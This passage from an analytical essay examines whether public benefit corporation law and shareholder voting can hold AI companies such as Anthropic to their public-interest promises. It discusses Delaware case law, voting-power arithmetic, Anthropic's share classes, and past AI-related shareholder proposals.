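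An injunction, a court order that blocks or compels an action, is more plausible than damages. A charter clause that protects directors from damages doesn't prevent an injunction. A judge could halt a merger until the board had considered the public benefit, and perhaps delay a model release for the same reason. But judges would be reluctant to decide how safe a model should be, so if the directors read the test results and discussed them properly, they could approve the same release a week later.

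A court would also have to act quickly. MPower signed its deal in March 2025, and the shareholders sued in August. The court refused to speed up the case and ruled sixteen months after the deal. If an AI company published a model's weights during a delay like that, no court order could retrieve every copy.

Directors who meet the statutory test have legally fulfilled their duties, so there is no breach to remedy. This also protects outsiders, so when Cook dismissed the MPower shareholders' main claim, the claim that the lenders had helped the directors breach their duties was dismissed too.

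### Selling the company to someone other than the highest bidder

The legal form matters more when a company is for sale. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control of it must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. They can't accept a lower bid on the grounds that the buyer would treat employees better or handle a dangerous technology more carefully.

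Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, for about $44 billion, shows how a company's legal form could matter to the public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in an article carried by Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Musk, because the offer was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. This would have been true, he argues, even if they had considered Musk "the wrong guy to police the public square". If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered what the sale would do to public debate.

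Gadinis makes the rule sound a little stricter than it is. Revlon applies once directors have decided to sell, and before that they have more freedom to keep a company independent. Twitter's board adopted a takeover defense ten days before it accepted Musk's offer. Gadinis's example shows that the law would have been an obstacle if the directors had wanted to accept less money from a buyer they trusted more, but it doesn't show that they actually had doubts about Musk.

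Cook's ruling was the first to decide whether Revlon binds a PBC. He separated what directors must do, which under Revlon is to get the best price, from how closely a court examines what they did. Earlier Delaware decisions had often mixed the two together. In a sale of control, courts normally apply a tougher test than the business judgment rule, asking whether the directors acted reasonably, because executives and advisers may have private motives for favoring a deal.

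Cook concluded that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because they must balance three interests and so can't pursue price alone. But he left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more closely than an everyday decision, which he called "'PBC' enhanced scrutiny". Under that standard, a judge might ask whether the way the directors balanced the three interests was outside the range of what is reasonable. The shareholders' complaint would have failed under either standard, so Cook didn't need to choose.

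It is therefore only partly right to say that PBCs are exempt from Revlon. Legal scholars had disagreed about this since PBCs were new. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 that Revlon would not apply to them. In the same year, Frederick Alexander and his co-authors suggested that courts might let directors decide how to divide a deal's value between shareholders and the public, but still check whether the directors had made reasonable efforts to maximize the total. Cook cites both views. He sits on a trial court, and Delaware's Supreme Court could still rule differently.

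Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed and disinterested PBC board should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm is listed as counsel on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, but Cook's reasoning supports their conclusion. If a careless rival offered $2 trillion for Anthropic and a more careful one offered $1.5 trillion, the directors could accept the lower bid without breaching a duty to maximize the price. They could also accept the higher bid if they first considered the other interests.

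### Becoming a PBC, and ceasing to be one

Until 2020, a Delaware company needed approval from the holders of two-thirds of its shares to become a PBC or stop being one. Shareholders who objected to becoming part of a PBC could in some cases demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a court. The 2017 code has a separate section on these votes and buyouts, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) does not. The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies, so the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves it.

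The online marketplace Etsy considered becoming a PBC in 2017, under the older rules, but decided against it. CNA reports that legal uncertainty was one of its reasons. Etsy therefore gave up its B Lab certification, which required companies like it to convert. Veeva Systems, a software company that had been listed as an ordinary corporation since 2013, converted in 2021, after Delaware had relaxed the rules. Etsy's concern about legal uncertainty would carry less weight today, because at least one court has ruled on PBC directors' duties, and that ruling strongly favors directors.

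Making it easier to become a PBC also made it easier to give up the status. xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, and had given up the status by May 2024. At that time Musk, who controlled xAI, was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. xAI's change of status became widely known only in 2025. Nevada's law applied rather than Delaware's, but in either state a simple majority requirement would not stop an owner with most of the votes.

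If Anthropic's board proposed giving up public benefit corporation status, the founders' 50.1% of the votes would be enough to approve it, unless the charter set a higher requirement. Outside shareholders could not block the change, nor could they force it through against the founders' wishes, which protects the mission as long as the founders believe in it.

The present section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation that has no shareholders from merging with a PBC, so a charity's assets can't pass into a for-profit company through such a merger.

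### Whom the directors answer to

Defenders of the PBC form argue that directors need permission to forgo profit. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense that Craigslist's controlling owners had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The owners said they were protecting the site's community-minded culture. The court replied that directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders, a principle that Cook repeats for ordinary companies. A PBC's directors could have defended the same culture as part of the company's purpose.

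Investors can also tell from the company's legal form that it may not put profit first. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Someone who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim that the company had promised to put profit first. The directors' duty also doesn't depend on who appoints them. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose would still bind the directors if the special share that lets the trust elect most of the board passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

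Critics reply that the PBC form frees directors from shareholders without making them answer to anyone else. A board that disappoints investors can cite the mission, while the people the mission should benefit have no right to sue. The MPower complaint described a deal that most shareholders had opposed, and the court dismissed the complaint without requiring the directors to show that they had considered the students. This fits the critics' account well, but Cook added that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the directors under another Delaware provision, amended in 2025, which also protects directors of ordinary companies. So the shareholders would probably have lost even if MPower had not been a PBC.

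The critics have a stronger case about the mission itself. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in the Boston 25 News article that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. She also worries about a Silicon Valley "bubble" whose members sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about how to measure that. The law does little to prevent this kind of mistake. Directors who sincerely overestimate how much good a model will do still legally count as informed and disinterested, as long as they have read the reports they were given.

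Permission to forgo profit helps directors who want to keep the company's promise when investors want them to break it, but it does not compel other directors to put the promise ahead of profit. If Anthropic's board stopped caring about the promise, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue the board, but under current law she would probably lose.

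## The argument that share ownership gives the public control

Shareholders can also vote, and a vote doesn't depend on persuading a judge. People who see a stock market listing as a form of public control rely mainly on this power. Their argument has five premises:

1. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company.
2. Shares carry votes.
3. Votes shape what the company does.
4. Shareholders want more than profit.
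5. Shareholders stand in for the public.

If all five are true, the public can use its shares to hold an AI company to its promises. If any of them is false, the argument fails, although a listing might still do some good in other ways.

### Buying shares and casting votes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave ordinary savers their first practical way to buy its stock, at about the price of a restaurant meal for two per share. But many people could buy shares and still own too little of the company between them to matter. If each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States bought one share at the offer price, they would spend about $28 billion and own about 2.5% of the company, compared with the roughly 1.8% that Dario Amodei owns alone.

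Defenders of the first premise can reply that people don't need to buy shares themselves, because pension and index funds buy them on behalf of millions of savers. This is true, but fund managers usually cast the votes. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) report that households owned 80% of listed US stock in 1970 but only 27% by the time they wrote, when institutions held 60%. The premise also doesn't apply to companies that stay off the stock market, as OpenAI has so far.

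Shares normally carry votes, but founders with supervoting shares can outvote everyone else. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) suggests a selfish reason for this arrangement. Investors pay less for a company if they expect its shareholders to vote for costly social measures, so a founder may block such votes before selling any stock. Hart and Zingales had earlier pointed out that a founder who wants the company to behave well may also keep control, so that later owners can't undo her work. Anthropic's founders say they have this less selfish motive, and the new shareholders have to trust them.

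One objection to the third premise is that shareholders elect directors but rarely decide policy. Most of their policy resolutions are advisory, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. Some proposals never reach a vote. In 1951 a federal court allowed the bus company Greyhound to exclude from its ballot a proposal to desegregate its buses, on the grounds that it wasn't a proper subject for shareholders. The SEC later allowed more proposals on major public issues, but companies and shareholders still disagree about which ones can be excluded.

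Directors who depend on shareholders for their seats may still act on a vote they could legally ignore. Broccardo and colleagues cite research on individual plants which found that companies facing resolutions from environmental investors cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions. This is decent evidence that a vote can influence a company without binding it, but it probably applies much less to a company whose founders can't lose a board election.

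### What shareholders would vote for

Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of profit as a company's goal, wrote in 1970 that executives should follow their shareholders' wishes, which "will generally be to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales agree that executives work for the shareholders but deny that shareholders care only about money. Some people pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken because they care about the effects on others. If such a person would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage, she would presumably want a company she owns to do the same. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to maximize shareholders' welfare, which includes their ethical concerns, rather than just the market value of their shares.

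Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders spend it on whatever causes they like. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since a dollar does as much good whether the company or the shareholder gives it away. But the argument fails when a company can prevent a harm more cheaply than anyone else can repair it. In their example, Walmart might do more good by ending its sales of high-capacity gun magazines than by paying out the profits for shareholders to spend on gun control. The argument fails even more clearly when an AI company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because shareholders can't use their dividends to recall the copies.

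Broccardo and colleagues worked out when a shareholder would vote for a measure that lowers profits. Let d be what the measure costs the company and h the value of the harm it prevents. Suppose a shareholder owns a fraction s of the company and values a dollar in someone else's pocket at λ times a dollar in her own. If the measure passes, she loses her part of the cost, sd. Everyone else gains h but bears the rest of the cost, (1 − s)d. She votes for the measure if

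λ[h − (1 − s)d] > sd

Suppose extra safety tests would cost Anthropic $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of expected harm to outsiders. The condition gives very different results for different owners.

| Shareholder | Own cost | Net gain to everyone else | Votes yes if she values another person's dollar at more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of 100 shares | About $7 | About $2 billion | $0.000000004 |
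| Owner of 1.8% | $18 million | About $2 billion | 0.9 cents |
| Owner of the whole company | $1 billion | $3 billion | 33 cents |

The small shareholder would vote for the tests even if she cared very little about other people. She might refuse to donate $7 to AI safety, since $7 alone would achieve almost nothing. But if the vote passes, every shareholder pays, and her $7 helps bring about a $2 billion gain. An owner with a large stake might be kinder and still vote no, because the tests would cost him millions.

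Broccardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a decision the chemical company DuPont made in 1984. DuPont could have burned the toxic chemical PFOA for about $19 million, but chose to release it into the Ohio River, causing about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned around 20% of the company, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million. A person with $500,000 spread across today's US stock market would have lost 19 cents on an equivalent holding. The example is hypothetical because DuPont's shareholders never voted on the decision, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in it.

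This result depends heavily on the small shareholder multiplying her slight concern for others by an enormous benefit. In their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales had assumed that she feels responsible only for her own fraction of the harm. Under that assumption, she votes for the safety tests if λh > d, however few shares she owns, so she would have to value a dollar to other people at more than 33 cents of her own money. In the paper's example, a company can earn $100 cleanly or earn $150 while doing $60 of damage. A shareholder chooses the clean option only if she values a dollar to other people at more than 83 cents of her own, and few people are that generous to strangers.

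The 2022 paper dropped this assumption as ad hoc, though it acknowledges some experimental evidence that people's concern doesn't rise in proportion to the benefit. This finding seems right, since few people feel a thousand times more strongly about saving $2 billion than about saving $2 million. The truth is probably somewhere between the two models. Small shareholders would then be more willing than large ones to vote for costly safety measures, but not nearly as willing as the table suggests.

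The model also assumes that everyone knows how much harm a measure would prevent. If a shareholder thought the safety tests would prevent only $500 million of harm, she would vote against them no matter how much she cared about other people, because the tests would cost more than the harm they prevented. Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on questions of preference on which managers have no special expertise, such as whether Walmart should sell certain magazines. Whether an AI model needs more testing is partly a technical question. Managers know the most about it, but they may also gain the most from a quick release.

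Competition can also weaken shareholders' reason to vote for the tests. Suppose a rival would release a similar model without the tests and cause $2.4 billion of the $3 billion of harm anyway. The tests would then prevent only $600 million of harm at a cost of $1 billion, so even a perfectly altruistic shareholder would vote against them. Hart and Zingales raise this dilemma for two competing companies, and leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause, so shareholders who shared its view of its rivals might well have voted with management.

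There is still some evidence for the fourth premise. Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues in *The New Corporate Governance*, including some campaigns for actions that may lower a company's market value. So at least some shareholders want more than profit. It is much less clear that the owners of a majority of an AI company's shares would accept a large loss for safety.

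### Voting compared with selling

A shareholder who dislikes what a company is doing can use her vote, which Broccardo and colleagues call "voice", or sell her shares, which they call "exit". Selling has little effect because someone who cares less about the problem can buy the shares. In their model, if a fifth of investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, share prices fall by only a fifth of what it would cost a company to become clean. Fewer than a fifth of the companies then clean up.

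If every company faced DuPont's choice and no investor valued a dollar to someone else at more than about 4 cents, no one would sell their shares and no company would clean up. But a binding vote would make every company clean up if most investors valued other people's dollars at even a billionth of their own. Real cases also suggest that selling shares puts little pressure on companies. Broccardo and colleagues cite a 1999 study that found divestment from apartheid South Africa had no effect on the share prices of South African companies.

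But selling shares has some advantages over voting. If most investors care only about money, a vote will fail, while a committed minority can still sell and perhaps change a few companies. Sales by well-known people and institutions also keep an issue in the news for longer than a single vote does. The case for voting assumes that a majority of investors can bind the company. Anthropic's new shareholders can't do that, so publicly selling their shares may be the better of two weak options.

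Shareholders who would vote for safety may still sell to someone who would abandon it. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it keeps a safety promise and $150 if it breaks that promise. A bidder offers $120 a share and announces that it will force the remaining shareholders to accept $110 once it has a majority. Each small shareholder knows her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she takes the $120 even if she would have voted against the takeover.

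A bidder who wanted to make a careless company careful would have to pay at least $150 for shares that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales conclude that an unrestricted takeover market pushes companies toward ignoring the harm they do, which they call an "amoral drift". They add that court rulings and takeover defenses now make takeovers difficult in the United States. The founders' majority also protects Anthropic from a takeover.

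### Investors who own the whole market

Even selfish investors might vote for safety if they own enough other companies. A large index fund holds shares in almost every listed company, so when one company harms the others, the fund bears some of the loss. Supporters of this argument call such a fund a "universal owner" and expect it to restrain harmful companies to protect the value of its whole portfolio.

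Suppose $2 billion of the $3 billion of harm in the earlier example would fall on other listed companies, perhaps through cyberattacks that used the untested model. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company would pay $10 million toward the tests and avoid $20 million of losses. It should vote for the tests even if its investors care only about their returns. An investor with the same motive who owned only the AI company would vote against them.

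The legal scholar Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, raised three objections to this argument as it applies to climate change. The first is that index funds have little influence over most of the companies that matter. He found that, among 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a global stock index, those in which insiders held more than 20% of the shares made up 61% of the total value. Outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, the figure was 94%. Such insiders often have much of their wealth in one company, so they have little reason to give up its profits for the benefit of others. The same objection applies to AI, since OpenAI is unlisted and Anthropic's founders can outvote every fund combined.

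Tallarita also argues that index funds don't bear the harm that falls on people and small businesses. If only $800 million of the harm in the example fell on listed companies, the tests would cost the fund $10 million and save it $8 million. The fund should then vote against the tests, even though society would lose $3 billion to save $1 billion. Some harms to the public even benefit these funds. If companies used AI to replace workers and paid out the savings as profit, a fund that owned those companies would gain from the job losses.

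His third objection is that one firm often manages many funds with conflicting interests. A technology fund that owned 1% of the AI company, but none of the companies at risk of cyberattacks, would lose $10 million from the tests and gain nothing. The firm would owe a duty to investors in both that fund and the broad index fund. Tallarita (2023), in *Fiduciary Deadlock*, adds that corporate managers owe duties to their own shareholders, which makes it harder for them to sacrifice their company's profits for the good of a portfolio. Directors of a PBC have more freedom to make that trade-off.

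The universal-owner argument is stronger for an AI catastrophe than for most other harms. If a reckless release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of halving the value of a $48 trillion stock market, the expected loss would be $24 billion. A fund with 1% of the market would bear $240 million of that, far more than its $10 million share of the cost of the tests. But the fund manager would have to believe the estimate and have enough votes to act on it.

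### Whether to leave the problem to government

Friedman thought that governments should deal with the harm companies do to others. He complained that executives who spend a company's money on social aims are in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, although no one elected them. Hart and Zingales answer that governments often fail to act, and that some good conduct, such as treating workers with dignity, is hard to write into a regulation. They also argue that a shareholder vote would prevent executives from pursuing pet causes. If shareholders care only about money, they can vote a proposal down.

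This deals well with Friedman's worry about executives, but the public doesn't elect shareholders either. A vote by Anthropic's shareholders to delay a new medical model would affect patients who had no say in it. But Friedman's advice to make money within the law works only if the law already deals with the harm. If no law covers a dangerous capability, a company can follow his advice and still endanger millions of people.

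A different worry is that companies' promises discourage governments from acting. One such promise came in 2019, when the Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives, committed its members to "deliver value" to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) found that most chief executives had signed without asking their boards for approval, before or afterward. The companies' governance guidelines mostly continued to put shareholders first.

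Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the promise was "mostly for show". In their view, corporate leaders have strong incentives not to protect other people beyond what benefits shareholders. They argue that accepting such promises would make those leaders less answerable to shareholders and raise false hopes that could delay laws that would actually protect people. They say they want such laws because they care about the people companies affect.

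Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism applies mainly to giving directors discretion, so it is a bigger problem for Anthropic's promise than for the case for shareholder voting. Anthropic can reply that it changed its charter, while the Roundtable's members only signed a statement. That difference is real, but the balancing duty still leaves Anthropic's directors the kind of discretion that Bebchuk and Tallarita distrust.

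Tallarita similarly warns that people who rely on index funds to slow climate change may become less willing to support costly regulation, though he doesn't claim to have measured this effect. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg financial columnist, replied to an early draft that the asset manager BlackRock would probably do something about climate change even if policymakers did not. Both could be right, because shareholder pressure can help where there is no law and also make a law less likely.

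### Whom the shareholders represent

Many Americans own some stock, but a small minority own most of it. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% of US families owned stock in 2022, including through funds and retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2025 the richest tenth of households owned about 87% of the stock and fund shares that households hold. The richest 1% owned about half, and the poorer half of households owned about 1%.

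Suppose 100 households owned all the shares of an AI company in these proportions, with 100 votes among them. Ten households would have 87 votes. If those ten opposed a proposal that the other 90 supported, it would lose by 87 votes to 13, but it would win by 90 to 10 if each household had one vote. Corporate voting is designed this way because people who invest more have more to lose if the business fails. But it makes shareholders a poor substitute for citizens when their interests differ.

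Rich shareholders and the rest of the public have much the same interests on some questions. A rich shareholder could die in an engineered pandemic like anyone else, so he has good reason to want AI companies to prevent one. Their interests differ more on how to share the gains from AI. A family with $10 million of stock could profit from the same automation that puts a translator out of work. A promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity is partly a promise about how to share those gains, and the shareholders with the most votes have the least need for the company to keep that part of it.

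Foreign investors held roughly 18% of US stock in 2025, according to estimates based on Federal Reserve data. An investor in London can therefore vote on Anthropic's directors, while an American who owns no shares can't. But shareholders still aren't representative of the world, because most people outside the richest countries own little or no US stock. Harm to those people may also have little effect on investors. Tallarita found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America had 52% of the world's people but accounted for 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

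People not yet born own nothing, and investors give little weight to benefits that arrive after their own lifetimes. Tallarita considers a measure that would benefit the world's companies by $1 trillion in 2150. A fund that owned 1% of the global economy would receive $10 billion of that. If the fund discounted the future by 2% a year, a rate in the range that most experts recommend for climate damage, it would pay up to $809 million for the measure in 2023. At 7%, which is closer to what stock market investors use, it would pay at most $2 million.

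Altruistic shareholders could give weight to all these people when they vote. Broccardo and colleagues assume that socially responsible investors care about everyone a company harms, wherever they live, but acknowledge that people tend to care more about their own communities. And the people an altruistic shareholder means to help can't replace her if she changes her mind. National governments give a vote to the translator who owns no stock, although they also exclude foreigners and future generations.

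## How far shareholder votes reach in practice

Shareholders who want to protect people outside the company can vote only on directors, mergers, charter changes and advisory proposals. In Delaware, the board has to approve a merger or charter change before shareholders vote on it, so shareholders can block either one but can't start it.

Shareholders don't vote on whether to train or release a model. At Anthropic, shareholders and trustees elect the directors, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to build, train, release and price Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A shareholder who wanted Anthropic to withhold the drug-finding model would have to help elect directors who would then overrule or replace the executives, and the company would probably have released the model by then.

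Shareholders can at least ask questions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. The question is sensible because a pause that costs a company nothing is weak evidence of its priorities, but shareholders have no binding vote on the answer.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

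The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
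| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, from a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Straits Times reported that three of the seven directors are in this group, and that Dario and Daniela Amodei are two of those three. So even if ordinary shareholders could outvote the founders, they would choose only a minority of the board.

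If every Class A share supported a proposal and Founder LLC opposed it, the proposal would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders also own Class A shares, which, according to Financial Express, give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% for all seven. If the founders voted together, they would have about 61% of the votes and everyone else about 39%.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to vote the Class F share. Protos pointed out that any four of the seven founders can therefore control Anthropic's general shareholder votes. Those four together own about 5.7% of the company on a fully diluted basis. If all the founders gave 80% of their shares to charity, as they have pledged, the same four would own about 1.1% and still control the vote. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep their vote.

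Issuing more stock doesn't weaken the founders' control either. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the founders would still have 50.1% of the vote through Class F, and each Class A share would carry half as much of the total vote as before. Amazon and Google could sell their Class N shares to outside buyers, who would usually receive voting Class A shares in exchange, but those buyers' votes would come out of the same 49.9%.

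Ordinary shareholders have one vote they might win. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class's powers or special rights. The founders own roughly 22% of Class A, so the other holders could block such an amendment. But the class vote protects the rights attached to their shares, not the company's mission. Delaware's Supreme Court has also read the rule narrowly. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, it held that shareholders had no separate class vote on an amendment that protected executives from some lawsuits.

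### If the founders disagree or leave

Ordinary shareholders could also decide a vote if the founders split evenly, because the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A when no majority of founders agrees. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but suppose one has left and the other six split three to three over a proposal for more safety testing. If 60% of the Class A votes favor it, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the proposal passes.

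Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not one of the seven members. According to Protos, the company acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

The Class F share expires after fewer than three founders remain, but reports differ on how long after. Lichtenberg gives a period of 90 days. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, describes a longer process that counts successors as well as founders and is followed by a transition period. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts the delay at about three years. If successors count, the founders' control could last long after most have retired.

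When the share expires matters because the most important decisions about AGI may come before then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects the founders' control to last well beyond the date when Anthropic anticipates the singularity, a point at which AI would advance too fast for people to follow. If so, the rules for a company without founders will have little effect on how Anthropic builds AGI, even though they favor ordinary shareholders most.

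Once the Class F share is gone, Class A will have all the votes on general matters, but the trust will still elect most of the board. KSL reports that the directors will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Shareholders could need three annual meetings to replace all the directors they elect. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, and most large US companies have since moved to electing every director each year.

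### Control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Many technology companies have founders whom no one can outvote, though the way Anthropic's founders keep control is unusual. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 while owning about 13% of the company, because each of his supervoting shares carries ten votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold ten-vote shares, and together they have had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in recent years. Elon Musk has an even larger share at SpaceX, with 85.1% of the votes.

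Zuckerberg, Page and Brin lose votes as they sell or give away their supervoting shares, so their control depends partly on keeping their money in the company. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes through Class F even as their shareholdings shrink, unless they give up so many shares that they lose their places in Founder LLC. But a founder of Anthropic has to persuade three others, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk can each decide alone.

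A proposal at any of these companies can fail even if most outside shareholders support it. To estimate their support, divide the share of all votes in favor, F, by the share of votes that insiders don't hold, 1 − I:

outside support = F / (1 − I)

The calculation assumes that every insider opposes the proposal and that everyone votes. If insiders hold 51% of the votes and a proposal wins 15% of all votes, its outside support is 15 ÷ 49, or about 31%. The table shows how small a proposal's share of all votes can be even when half of the outside votes support it.

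| Company | Insiders | Insiders' share of votes | Total vote if half the outsiders are in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 85.1% | About 7% |
| Anthropic | The seven founders, including their Class A shares | About 61% | About 19% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 20% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 51% | About 25% |

The estimate is too low if many outsiders don't vote. Suppose insiders hold 51% of the voting power and cast all of it against a proposal, while a fifth of the outside shares aren't voted. If the proposal wins 15% of the votes cast, it has the support of about 35% of the outside shares that voted, rather than 31%. The estimate is too high if some insiders vote for the proposal.

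Alphabet's shareholders have voted repeatedly on a proposal to give every share one vote. It has usually won around 30% of all votes, which means that roughly 60% of the votes from outside shareholders were in favor. Page and Brin could defeat it every time because their shares carry extra votes, which the proposal would have removed.

### What happened to proposals about AI

Amazon, Apple and Microsoft give each share one vote and have no controlling shareholder, so an AI proposal there can pass if enough investors vote for it. None had passed at any of the three by the end of 2025, so the founders' extra votes at Meta and Alphabet can't fully explain why such proposals fail.

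Some shareholder proposals for more disclosure about AI came fairly close to passing. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, asked Apple to report on how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The proposal won 37.5% of the votes. That December the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to report on the risks of training AI on improperly obtained data, and won about 36%.

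Support for disclosure stopped growing. The same conservative group brought a similar proposal about data to Apple in February 2025, and it lost by a wide margin. Alphabet investors also failed that year to win an assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights.

In 2024, investors asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the dangers of misinformation from generative AI. The proposal won roughly a sixth of the total vote at each company, but about 43% of the votes from outside shareholders at Meta and 34% at Alphabet.

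It is harder to tell whether even a well-supported proposal changes what a company does. In July 2023 Microsoft promised to publish an annual report on responsible AI, as part of a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. That December, about a fifth of its shareholders' votes supported a proposal for a report on AI and misinformation. Microsoft published its first responsible AI report five months later, but the vote can't have been the original reason for it.

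In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how well the company checks whether customers use its technology to violate human rights. Microsoft had already cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit in September, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The investors who backed the proposal may have added to the pressure, but the newspaper's evidence came first and was much more specific.

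These advisory proposals asked only for reports and assessments, and none would have stopped a model's release. A board that lost such a vote could have published a bland report. Under the four-part test, such proposals can give outsiders better information, but they don't provide a consequence.

### Meta and child safety

For several years, Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal that the company set child-safety targets and publish figures showing whether harm to children on its platforms was falling. In 2023 and 2024, it won roughly 15% to 20% of the total vote. Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes, so this was between 38% and 51% of the votes he didn't control. The company opposed the proposal, and it failed each time.

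The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. If Zuckerberg still owned about 13% of the company, he would bear about $2.3 billion of the full cost. Other shareholders would bear about $15.7 billion, although they had only 39% of the votes when the proposals failed.

This is good evidence that outside shareholders can identify a serious risk before a founder accepts that it needs more attention, but weaker evidence that passing the proposal would have prevented the harm. Meta could have published the targets and figures the proposal requested without changing its products. Still, annual figures would have made a worsening problem harder for the board to miss and given outsiders something to check.

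The settlement also shows that the financial consequences of harm can come years later. A company may still be able to compensate its users then, but no payment could undo an engineered pandemic, so shareholders who rely on legal costs to alert them to dangers would learn about that one far too late.

### How fund managers and their advisers vote

At most large companies, the result of a contested vote depends heavily on a few firms that manage index funds. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together often hold around a fifth of a large US company's shares. At a company without a controlling shareholder, a proposal that all three oppose needs 62.5% of the other votes to pass, assuming everyone votes.

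BlackRock and Vanguard have become reluctant to support social and environmental proposals. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock supported about 4% of such proposals worldwide. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States that season. Both said many proposals were too prescriptive, asked for things the companies already did, or had little to do with long-term returns to shareholders.

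The managers' objections to some badly written proposals are reasonable. A fund that holds shares in thousands of companies also can't study every vote closely, and its clients disagree about politics. But if managers support only proposals that clearly raise a company's own returns, they won't support some of the proposals that would best test a public-benefit promise.

Many investors also rely on proxy advisers, firms that research ballot questions and recommend how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis dominate this business. They usually judge a proposal for more disclosure by whether the company already reports as much as its peers and whether it has had serious controversies. This works reasonably well for ordinary risks but is less useful if every leading AI company discloses too little about the same danger.

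Proxy advisers have lost some of their influence. Glass Lewis said in October 2025 that from 2027 it would stop offering one standard set of recommendations and would help clients apply their own policies. BlackRock and Vanguard now let some fund investors choose a voting policy. A saver who cares about AI safety could have part of her fund's votes cast to reflect that concern, but she would usually have to choose from a short list of general policies. Few savers are likely to choose a policy at all.

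Private pressure has also become riskier for large asset managers. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that a large investor might lose the right to report its holdings on a simpler form if it ties its votes for directors to a particular demand. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance. Managers can still explain their views, but they now have reason to avoid saying they will vote against a director unless the company changes course.

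### New limits on proposals

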